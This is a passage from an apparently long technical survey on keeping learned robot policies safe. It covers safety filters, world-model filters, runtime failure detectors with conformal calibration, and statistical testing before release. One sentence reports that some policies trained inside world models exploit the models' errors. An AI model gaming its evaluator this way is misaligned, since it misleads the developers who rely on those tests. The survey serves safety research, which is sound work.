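A predictive safety filter has the same requirements and guarantee as model predictive control (MPC), so it also depends on a correct model. It usually needs more computation than other filters because it solves an optimisation problem at every step.

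### Filters that work from camera images

All these filters need a state that an engineer can define, but no formula measures how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. Researchers therefore now train filters on camera images. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a filter works. A network compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a world model predicts how it changes with each action. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier learns to recognise them. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces an estimate of V and a fallback policy that steers away from failure. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the fallback if V is too low.

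Agrawal and colleagues also let a user set a new limit by supplying an image of what to avoid, such as objects swept into the wrong part of a table. They calibrated how similar a scene must be to that image before it counts as a failure. The calibration covers this similarity measure but not errors in V.

A safety filter that relies on a world model inherits the model's mistakes. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in the training data. Three existing filters intervened too late, and the car crashed. One of them monitored disagreement among several predictive networks, but the networks agreed on the wrong prediction.

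Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image, much as an estimator compares a predicted range reading with the real one. From the recent errors it sets a radius q, up to a maximum fixed in advance, and then calculates

V̄ = the lowest V(z) among all latent states z within q of the prediction

and uses V̄ in place of V. When predictions are accurate, q is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery area the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time.

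Another experiment replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived ten steps late, the proposed filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. Its extra search raised the computing time from about 18 ms to 39.6 ms per step, which is still fast enough for a controller running 15 times a second.

The method becomes more cautious only after observing a bad prediction, so it can't prevent an accident caused by the first one. Cao and Bansal proved a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but offer no formal guarantee of safety.

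### How an override affects the task

An override can leave a robot safe but unable to finish its job. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with an arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched completely to the fallback prevented every spill, but the success rate stayed at 38% because the arm stalled instead. A filter that chose the safe action closest to the policy's proposed action also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

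Even a small change to an action can make a policy fail if it puts the robot in a situation the policy wasn't trained on. In the sorting task, Römer and colleagues compared their filter, which only slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path, with a barrier function that pushed the arm sideways, away from the person's hand. The push often moved the arm into positions that were missing from the demonstrations, where the policy could not recover. The success rate was 43% with the barrier function and 80% with their filter. Pausing the arm did not give the policy unfamiliar inputs, because it received joint angles and images but no speeds. Braking on the path works when a person will soon move away, but a fixed obstacle would block the arm indefinitely.

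### Learning under a teacher controller

A filter can also make training on a physical machine safer, because a penalty or constraint in the training objective takes effect only after the policy has made a mistake. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) used this approach with a four-legged robot. It builds on *Simplex*, an established design in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one.

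The learning policy, or student, controls the robot while its height, speed and other quantities stay in an inner region, well within their limits. A buffer zone separates this region from the limits to allow time for sensing, computing and moving. When the robot reaches the buffer, a teacher controller takes over. It updates a physical model of the robot from the latest readings, calculates a feedback rule that returns the robot to the inner region, and then gives control back to the student. The student learns from its own experience and from the teacher's corrections, which count for more when the robot is close to its limits.

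The student had practised walking at 0.6 m/s in a simulator, but the real robot had to walk at 0.35 m/s. After five minutes of training (20 episodes of 15 seconds), the robot walked safely with the teacher switched off. With the teacher available, it also withstood kicks, pushes and loads dropped onto its back, none of which had occurred in training. In a simulation with uneven, icy ground, the trained system completed a course in 45 seconds, compared with 56 for the teacher alone. Two other designs with backup controllers failed in that simulation, one with a fall and the other with a collision.

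The teacher's proof assumes that the gap between its model and the real robot stays below a known bound. Mao and colleagues added a mechanism that estimates this gap and compensates when it grows too large. Their evidence from the real robot is mainly videos and plots of individual runs, which show that a policy can learn quickly under a teacher but not how often the teacher would fail.

### Layered limits in a cooling plant

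DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) described an early industrial system that combined several simple safeguards. The software ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software chose the best combination that met a set of safety constraints. The system searched with a learned model rather than using a learned policy, but it needed the same protection as a learned policy.

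The system had eight safety mechanisms. One discarded any action in which the software had low confidence. The chosen action had to satisfy limits written by the plant's operators, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary rules. Engineers had also restricted the software to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings. Energy savings still averaged around 30%.

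The second check didn't depend on the cloud software, so a fault there could not disable it. The plant was also easy to protect because its decisions were five minutes apart and a complete conventional controller was ready to take over.

### Machines with no easy safe state

A legged robot, unlike a wheeled cart, needs power to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts the power therefore makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Falls also happen in normal operation. IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots* describes how Digit, Agility's humanoid, collapsed at a trade show while stacking boxes.

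One improvement is a *Category 1 stop*, which keeps the power on until the machine has stopped, then cuts it. Agility added this to Digit in 2025, along with a dedicated safety computer and an emergency stop button on the robot, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* notes that safety standards then existed for stationary robots but not for mobile ones that have to balance. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reported that Agility was leading work on a standard for these mobile robots.

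In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without the physical barriers that earlier Digits required. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the robot detects people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it dropped to its knees when a person came round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall than a standing one, so kneeling is a reasonable substitute for the cart's standstill.

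However, the robot needs time to lower itself. If this took 2 seconds and a person approached at 1.5 m/s, the robot would have to start while the person was still 3 m away, but someone coming round a corner may first appear much closer. The robot also has to keep its balance on the way down, so its fallback needs power, working sensors and a sound balance controller at a moment when one of them may have failed. Similarly, the filter on the four-legged robot in Cinun and Hu's tests could command it to stop moving, but a separate walking policy had to keep it on its feet.

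## Detecting failure while the policy runs

A *failure detector* monitors a running policy and raises an alarm when the run looks likely to fail, so that a fallback controller or a person can take over. It is meant for failures that a safety filter doesn't act on because they break no written limit, such as a robot dropping the towel it is folding.

Most detectors compute a score at every step, and a higher score means the run looks less like a success. The alarm goes off the first time the score exceeds a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of failed runs that set off an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs that do. Many researchers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Random guessing gives 50%. Nearly all the evidence comes from robots trained by imitation.

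### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Developers rarely have enough recorded failures to choose a threshold from them. *Conformal calibration* needs only successful runs. The developers record N of them, take the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak with rank

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 19 runs and a target of 5%, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score among the 19.

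If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions as the 19, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. With only 18 runs, the formula would require a 19th peak, so a 5% target needs at least 19 runs.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developers might have recorded. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low, and there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%.

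Calibration also does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that gave every run a random score would meet the 5% target and catch about 5% of failures. Agia (2026) points out in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that guaranteeing failure detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

Scores often rise and fall during a normal run, so many detectors use a *conformal band*, a threshold that changes over time. At each step, the threshold equals the average score of the successful runs plus a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run stays below the band from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α.

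### Unfamiliar observations

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which looks for observations unlike those in successful runs. In the first stage, a network learns to convert each observation (features of the camera images and the state of the robot) into a list of numbers that resembles random noise. Familiar observations produce numbers near zero, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce larger numbers. The observation's score is the sum of the squares of these numbers. The second stage uses scores from successful runs of the policy to set a conformal band, a threshold that varies over the course of a run, and flags a likely failure when a score exceeds it.

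Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others on four simulated tasks and on two real tasks for a pair of Franka arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They provoked failures in simulation by moving the camera up 10 cm partway through a run, and in the towel task by pulling at the towel, crumpling it beforehand or swapping it for one of a new colour. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A developer would have to choose one score in advance, so accuracy in practice would probably be a little lower. The best detection times were shorter, on average, than a successful run. Alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as a hammer slipping as one arm passed it to the other.

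An unfamiliar observation doesn't always lead to failure. A policy may still work well with a new tablecloth, for example. FIPER therefore checks both whether the observation is unfamiliar and whether the policy is uncertain about which action to take (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*).

FIPER scores how unfamiliar an observation is using two networks. The first has fixed random weights and converts the policy's internal summary of the observation into a set of numbers. The second is trained on successful runs to reproduce those numbers. Its error serves as the score because it tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations.

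To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate many plans from the same observation and calculates their *entropy*, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading here because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two tight groups of plans that are far apart. The variance is then high even though every plan is clear, but the entropy stays fairly low. FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

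Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). Its balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair, and averaged 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's score. The next table shows how the results depend on the alarm rule, and gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the time limit.

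| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, step-by-step threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score, step-by-step threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The 78% comes from the rule in the top row, whose threshold limits false alarms at each step separately. A run has many steps, which give it many chances to cross the threshold. The conformal guarantee applies to the band but not to this rule, yet the band's false-alarm rate was still above its targets of 1% to 10%. A likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and starting positions that were missing from the calibration runs.

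### Movements that a world model did not predict

A sequence of images can be abnormal even if each image looks familiar, as when a needle slowly slides out of a gripper. A world model can reveal this because the camera images then differ from its predictions.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a failure detector for the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot used in research, in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their world model learns which images could plausibly follow four recent images and the next four commands in a successful run. The detector then scores how implausible the actual image is. They calibrated the threshold for each task on 19 successful runs with a 5% target. They then tested the detector on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two real ones (pulling back artificial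 tissue and inserting a shunt).

With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. With a fixed camera, which shows less of the contact between tool and object, the detector caught only 46.2%. The experimenters caused 230 of the failures themselves, for instance by forcing the gripper open. The wrist-camera detector caught 98.7% of those but 87.8% of the natural failures. The 87.8% figure is the better guide to ordinary use.

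The choice of score greatly affected detection. When Huang and colleagues used the same world model but scored the difference between the actual image and a single predicted one, the detection rate with the wrist camera dropped to 19.7%. A task can often continue in several acceptable ways, and with only one prediction, all but one of them look like errors.

### Fast and slow detectors

Agia's system, Sentinel, combines two detectors that work at different speeds. The fast one, STAC, compares successive plans. If a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again, the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. If the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, the overlapping parts differ. Since a policy may generate different plans by chance, STAC samples a batch of plans each time and measures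 the distance between successive batches. The score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run.

A robot can also fail without such disagreement, by standing still or smoothly putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model such as GPT-4o, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model classifies the run as fine or failing. A reply took 14 seconds on average, which Agia considers acceptable because such failures are less urgent than erratic movement. Sentinel stops the robot if either detector raises an alarm.

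Agia tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that had to push a chair into place, in ten failed and ten successful runs.

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten failures are too few for a precise estimate, since even a perfect result would be consistent with a true detection rate of about 70%. The simulated tests show more clearly why the two detectors should be combined. When two mobile robots had to close a box and mostly failed erratically, STAC classified 96% of runs correctly. In tests where the policies mostly failed smoothly, STAC detected 44% of failures and Sentinel detected 93%, though Sentinel's false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher.

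Other teams got worse results from both kinds of detector. In the FIPER tests, STAC's balanced accuracy averaged 68%. Römer and colleagues concluded that a score summed from the start of a run detects failures mainly because failed runs last longer. Xu and colleagues found that STAC usually raised the alarm only after a successful run would have finished. STAC also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for FAIL-Detect's score. Huang and colleagues used a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to judge the surgical tasks. It detected about a fifth of the failures and raised false alarms in at least 12% of the successful runs.

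### The policy's internal activations

FAIL-Detect and FIPER learn to recognize success on a single task. A vision-language-action model may receive a new instruction every few minutes, which is too often to collect calibration runs for each one. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that also works on new tasks. It relies on the observation that the internal activations of a failing vision-language-action model tend to fall in the same region whatever the task.

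At each step, SAFE feeds the activations from the policy's last layer into a network of one or two layers, which outputs a failure score. One version adds up the outputs over time, and another uses a recurrent network. Unlike FAIL-Detect and FIPER, SAFE trains on both successful and failed runs, with one label per run. It then uses successful runs on the training tasks to set a conformal band for the score.

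SAFE was tested in simulation on three policies, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST, and on a real Franka arm running π₀-FAST on 13 tasks. Across the simulated tests, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 82% of the time on training tasks and 77% to 78% on new tasks. The best other method reached 74% on new tasks. On the real arm, SAFE did as well as or better than every other method. It adds less than a millisecond per step. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, so SAFE detected those failures but didn't predict them.

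### Most alarms are false when failures are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on runs with many failures, but a policy good enough to release should fail rarely. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs, and its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 runs there are 10 failures, and the detector catches 9. It also raises false alarms in about 50 of the 990 successful runs, so only about 15% of its alarms (9 of about 59) are real.

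If the policy failed in half its runs, the same detector would raise 450 real alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. An unchanged detector therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves. At a 1% failure rate, only one in 39 alarms from the top rule in the FIPER table would be real.

In the first example, half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate dropped to about 0.9%. The calibration formula requires at least 109 successful runs for that rate, instead of 19, and the higher threshold would also miss more failures.

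If stopping always prevents the failure, a 15% chance of failure justifies stopping when the interruption would do less than 15% as much harm as the failure. A brief pause before a robot touches a patient easily meets that condition, but stopping a packing line each time a box might fall probably doesn't. A person who has to respond to every alarm may also start to ignore them.

### When conditions change

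The bound on false alarms holds only if new successful runs resemble those used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists common reasons they may not, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior.

Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect on real robots under normal conditions, then crumpled the towel or changed its colour. Most scoring methods did worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The robot was often slower or jerkier in those successful runs, which raised its scores. Calibrating again under the new conditions helped, but it requires successful runs from each new setting. After a change in conditions, the detector can also miss failures if they happen to produce low scores.

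Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare SAFE for such changes. They add clutter and irrelevant objects to familiar scenes, reword the instructions, and run the policy again under these conditions. They then use both the new and the original runs to train the detector and set its threshold, without changing the policy.

Rajaprakash and colleagues' evaluation on a real Franka arm included new objects, new tasks and different lighting. They measured the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Averaged over many thresholds, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for π₀ and from 0.75 to 0.81 for π₀-FAST. But because more than half of the runs failed, an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73 for π₀ and 0.77 for π₀-FAST. The improved detector therefore scored lower than a constant alarm for π₀ and only slightly higher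 for π₀-FAST.

Adding variety to the calibration runs makes them more similar to later runs, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the detector may still do badly after changes unlike those they introduced.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

A cart moving at 2 m/s needs 0.5 m to stop. If the alarm comes 0.6 m from the wall, the cart has 0.05 seconds to start braking. If it comes at 0.4 m, the cart cannot stop in time. The surgical detector took 0.98 seconds on average, and the cart would travel almost 2 m in that time. A late alarm matters less in tasks such as grasping, where a robot that misses can usually try again.

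Detection time is usually measured from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how long after the first mistake the alarm came. A useless detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every run would also score well. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) therefore went through 500 simulated runs for each of three policies frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly departed from its task and when it recovered, if it did.

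These labels reveal a weakness in SAFE's training, which treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal steps at the beginning. Ma and colleagues show examples in which SAFE's alarm came too early or too late. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that the version of SAFE that adds up its outputs raised the alarm late in three of four settings, in one of them by an average of 27% of the run's length.

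FailureSpot also uses the policy's activations, but its detector first learns from warning signs that a program computes from the planned actions, such as disagreement between successive plans and unusually small or large movements. Ma and colleagues then add frame-by-frame labels for 15% of the runs on the training tasks, chosen because the detector was least certain about them.

On new tasks with the π₀ policy, the detector scored a moment of failure higher than a normal moment 91% of the time, compared with 77% for SAFE. With π₀-FAST the figures were 86% and 82%, and with OpenVLA the detector did not improve on SAFE. At the most accurate threshold, the average alarm came before the average onset of failure. That is encouraging, but an average can combine alarms that came far too early with others that came too late.

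The labelled onset of failure also differs from the point of no return, which depends on the response to the alarm. A cart whose fallback brakes at only 2 m/s² needs its alarm by 1 m from the wall, not 0.5 m. *RESCUE* (2026) examined 128,340 alternative continuations of 1,562 runs by vision-language-action models and found that whether a run could still succeed depended on the intervention available. Some detectors scored well on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but acting on their alarms did more harm than good once the calculation included false alarms, how often runs failed and the drawbacks of intervening.

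### Failures that leave no trace

FAIL-Detect, FIPER, STAC and the surgical detector might all fail to raise an alarm when a robot arm that should pick up a red cup reaches smoothly for the blue one beside it. Both cups are familiar, so the observations look normal. Successive plans agree with each other, and the arm and the cup move as a world model predicts. The detectors might also miss a policy that has learned the wrong goal and pursues it competently.

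Such failures can be common. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) counted how often a robot policy went for the wrong object first on 16 benchmark tasks. On one task, placing a cube to the right of a bowl, the policy was recorded doing so in all 16 runs. The counts are upper limits, because the benchmark sometimes records this error when it hasn't happened. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found three recurring patterns in their failed runs: repeated attempts that achieve nothing, standing still, and large movements without progress. All three show up in the robot's motion, which FailureSpot's automatic warning signs measure.

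Some failures trigger only one kind of detector. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that missed a bowl and continued to the plate with an empty gripper. The movement is smooth, so STAC might well miss the failure, but SAFE raised alarms in similar cases.

A detector needs information about the instruction to recognise the wrong cup. Sentinel's video judge has the task description, but so did the reward models that gave high scores for pulling the wrong drawer. SAFE might learn to recognise wrong-object failures if its training runs include enough of them, since a policy's activations partly reveal which task it is carrying out. SAFE's published accuracy combines all kinds of failure, so it doesn't show whether SAFE can recognise these.

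Another option is to separate the choice of object from the movement. In *FIT-MAC* (2026), one model finds the candidate objects in the camera image, and a vision-language model picks the target before the arm reaches for it. In one failed run, the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to a cookie box, but the vision-language model chose the bowl next to a ramekin, and the arm grasped it without difficulty. Because the system had made its choice explicit, a person or another program could have checked it before the arm moved.

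## Testing a policy before release

Filters and detectors can limit the damage a policy does, but someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to release. They usually base that decision on a series of test runs, though even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it might seem.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the cart stops correctly in all of 100 test runs. If its policy fails with probability p in each run, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For p = 3% that is still about 5%, so a 3% failure rate is just about compatible with the record. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean runs is the p that solves

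(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. (A two-sided interval, like the one in the earlier shield example, gives a slightly higher limit, 3.6% for 100 runs.) Showing that a car crashes on fewer than one trip in a million therefore takes three million trips without a crash. If one crash occurs, the test takes about 4.7 million trips.

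The rule assumes independent runs under the same conditions as in use, so 100 runs without a failure on a dry floor don't show how often the policy would fail on a wet one. It also assumes that the developers chose the policy before the test. If they train 20 policies that each fail in 3% of runs and test each one 100 times, there is a 62% chance that at least one will complete all its runs without a failure. They would have to test that policy again on new runs before claiming anything about its failure rate.

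### Two thousand hours in a data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran learned policies for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room had 10 or 11 cooling units that blew cold air towards the servers. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speed and water valve of the units it controlled.

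No available simulator was accurate enough, so Zhan and colleagues trained the policy entirely on logs from the existing PID controllers, which covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. The main danger of this method, called *offline reinforcement learning*, is that the critic overestimates the value of actions that rarely appear in the logs. To counter this, they penalised the policy for departing from the logged actions. The reward also penalised fan power, valve opening and high air temperatures.

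The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units, then six, then all of them. The ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' was 14% to 21% lower than under PID control, and the policy broke no safety or operating limit. In one room, the ratio fell from 4.3% to 3.4%, a saving of just under 1% of the servers' energy.

If a policy runs for 2,000 hours without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 3/2,000 per hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about 13 violations, so the record alone rules out only rates higher than that. Ruling out a rate above one a year would take about three years of continuous operation without a violation.

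Even 13 is optimistic, because neighbouring hours share the same weather, workload and equipment and so aren't independent. PID also still controlled most of the units for part of the time. In the energy comparison, the policy controlled every unit in two runs, which lasted 24 and 55 hours. Those runs alone would exclude only rates above one violation every 26 hours. But the temperatures are more informative than a count of violations. The air supplied to the servers stayed well below the 25 °C limit, which is better evidence than if it had repeatedly come close to the limit.

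Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported energy savings aren't always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save themselves. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, for example, the PID figures came from daytime periods of about seven hours in May, while the policy controlled all the units day and night in the autumn. The best-known figure in the field, Google's 40% reduction in cooling energy from 2016, drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has fallen behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

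### Searching a simulator for rare failures

In a simulator, testers can choose the conditions, so they don't have to wait for rare ones. Suppose the cart crashes only when its brakes are weak and its load is heavy, and each condition independently occurs in one run in 1,000. The cart then crashes in one run in a million. The testers instead simulate weak brakes in half of the runs and heavy loads in half, so about a quarter of the runs end in a crash. To correct for this, they count each crash as (0.001/0.5)², or four millionths of a crash. From 1,000 runs with 250 crashes, they would estimate

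250 × 0.000004 / 1,000 = 0.000001

crashes per run, with a typical error of about 5%. Ordinary random sampling would need over 300 million runs to be as precise. This technique, *importance sampling*, works only if the testers guess correctly which conditions matter.

An algorithm can search for failures that testers can't guess. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second policy controls disturbances such as sensor noise or the movements of pedestrians. It earns reward for making the tested policy fail, and more reward if the disturbances are likely. Without the extra reward, the search would mostly find useless cases, such as total brake failure, in which any policy would crash. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and reported that this sped up the testing of automated cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

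A search that finds no failure doesn't justify a 3/n limit on the failure rate, because its runs aren't a random sample. Any failure rate calculated from a simulator also depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### Reusing an old policy's logs

A company that wants to replace one policy with another may already have thousands of recorded runs of the old one. *Off-policy evaluation* uses them to estimate how well the new policy would have done, by giving more weight to runs in which the old policy happened to act as the new one would. The weight of a run with T steps is

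w = [π_new(a₁|o₁)/π_old(a₁|o₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|o_T)/π_old(a_T|o_T)]

Runs logged under an old policy can be used to estimate how well a new policy would perform. Each run gets a weight w, the product over its steps of π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o), where a is the action taken at that step and o is everything observed up to that point. Averaging w times the return over the logged runs gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

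However, the product w of many ratios varies enormously. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 at every step and the new one with probability 0.6. Each ratio is 1.2 when the old policy brakes and 0.8 when it doesn't, so its average is 1 and the average of its square is 1.04. If the steps are independent, the average of w² over T steps is 1.04ᵀ, and the variance of w is 1.04ᵀ − 1. The variance is about 1.2 after 20 steps, 50 after 100 steps and 2,500 after 200 steps, or ten seconds for a policy that acts 20 times a second.

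If each logged run has T steps, n runs give roughly as much information as n/1.04ᵀ direct tests of the new policy. A thousand runs are then equivalent to about 20 tests if each run has 100 steps, and to less than one test if each has 200. Developers can avoid this loss of information in longer runs by learning a model or a value function from the logs, but these may be wrong about actions that the logs don't contain.

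Importance weights can't be used to evaluate a new policy from a PID controller's logs, because the controller always gives the same command for the same inputs and the logs therefore don't show the effects of alternatives. Zhan and colleagues had only such logs, so they compared candidate policies with other offline tests and inspected the commands each would have given before letting any policy control cooling units.

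### Tests that may stop early

Real trials take time, so testers want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But repeating an ordinary statistical test until it shows a significant difference makes a false positive more likely. If two policies are equally good and testers apply a test with a 5% error rate to all the data so far after each of ten equal batches of runs, they will wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time.

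A *sequential test* avoids this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Abraham Wald developed the classic version in the 1940s. Suppose a 1% failure rate is acceptable, a 5% rate is not, and the testers allow a 5% chance of rejecting an acceptable policy and a 5% chance of accepting an unacceptable one. They keep a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, and each success adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041. They reject the policy if the score reaches 2.94 and accept it if the score falls to −2.94.

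In a sequential test, a policy that never fails passes after 72 runs, and the testers reject one that fails twice in its first eight runs. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs 181 runs. The sequential test reduces the number of runs most for policies that are clearly good or clearly bad, but it may need more runs than the fixed test for a policy with a failure rate between 1% and 5%.

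### Testing inside a world model

Developers can test a policy without a robot by using a world model to generate the camera images it acts on. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google DeepMind's video model Veo 2 for this purpose. Given images from the robot's four cameras and the policy's planned movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy plans its next movements from those images, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot in the video completed the task.

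The researchers compared these judgments with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the generated tests ranked the versions accurately, but the predicted success rates were too low.

The researchers also changed scenes with an image editor, then rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the world model predicted that unfamiliar toys lying nearby would lower the success rate least, a coloured cloth would lower it more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would lower it most. The real results largely matched these predictions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but four kinds of change are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

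Generated scenes also allow tests that would be dangerous in reality. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first removing a pair of scissors. The policy behaved the same way when the researchers staged these scenes with real props.

Later world models have matched real success rates more closely. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for three policies on four tasks, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies. The second figure comes from an easier test, because the world model replayed recorded actions and the policies never reacted to its images.

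A world model can correctly predict how often a policy fails but mispredict the types of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid. It distinguished planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. In the simulator with a two-armed robot, the world models mispredicted the rates of these failures by an average of 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points.

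Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success in the simulator. In 95.2% of their comparisons for the two-armed robot, the world models underestimated the change in success. A policy that looks reliable in a world model may therefore fail when someone moves an object slightly.

A world model's errors can make a policy look better or worse than it is. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, while *DreamTrue* (2026) describes world models that showed failed grasps as successes. Its improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, measured against a simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a world model that predicts familiar policies' results well may not do as well with a policy that reaches new states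 or exploits the model's errors, as some policies trained inside a world model have done.

A few real trials can correct a known bias in a world model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts 60% success over 1,000 scenes. In 50 further scenes, real trials succeed 12 percentage points more often than the model predicts, so the corrected estimate is 72%. If the predictions match the real outcome in 84% of scenes, this estimate is about as precise as one from 64 real trials alone. The method saves few real trials unless the model predicts nearly every individual run correctly.

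### Release, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated tests to decide whether to release a policy, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller instead. Developers first write a *deployment contract*, which specifies how likely different levels of noise, delay and other disturbances are in use and sets a maximum failure rate (5% in this paper).

A search then picks conditions to simulate, favouring those that are likely under the contract, close to the boundary between success and failure, and still uncertain. From the results, a neural network estimates the policy's risk p̂. Jang and colleagues calibrate this network on about 500 other policies, much as developers calibrate a failure detector on successful runs. The calibration gives a safety margin q, and the rule is

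release if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05; reject if p̂ > 0.05; otherwise abstain

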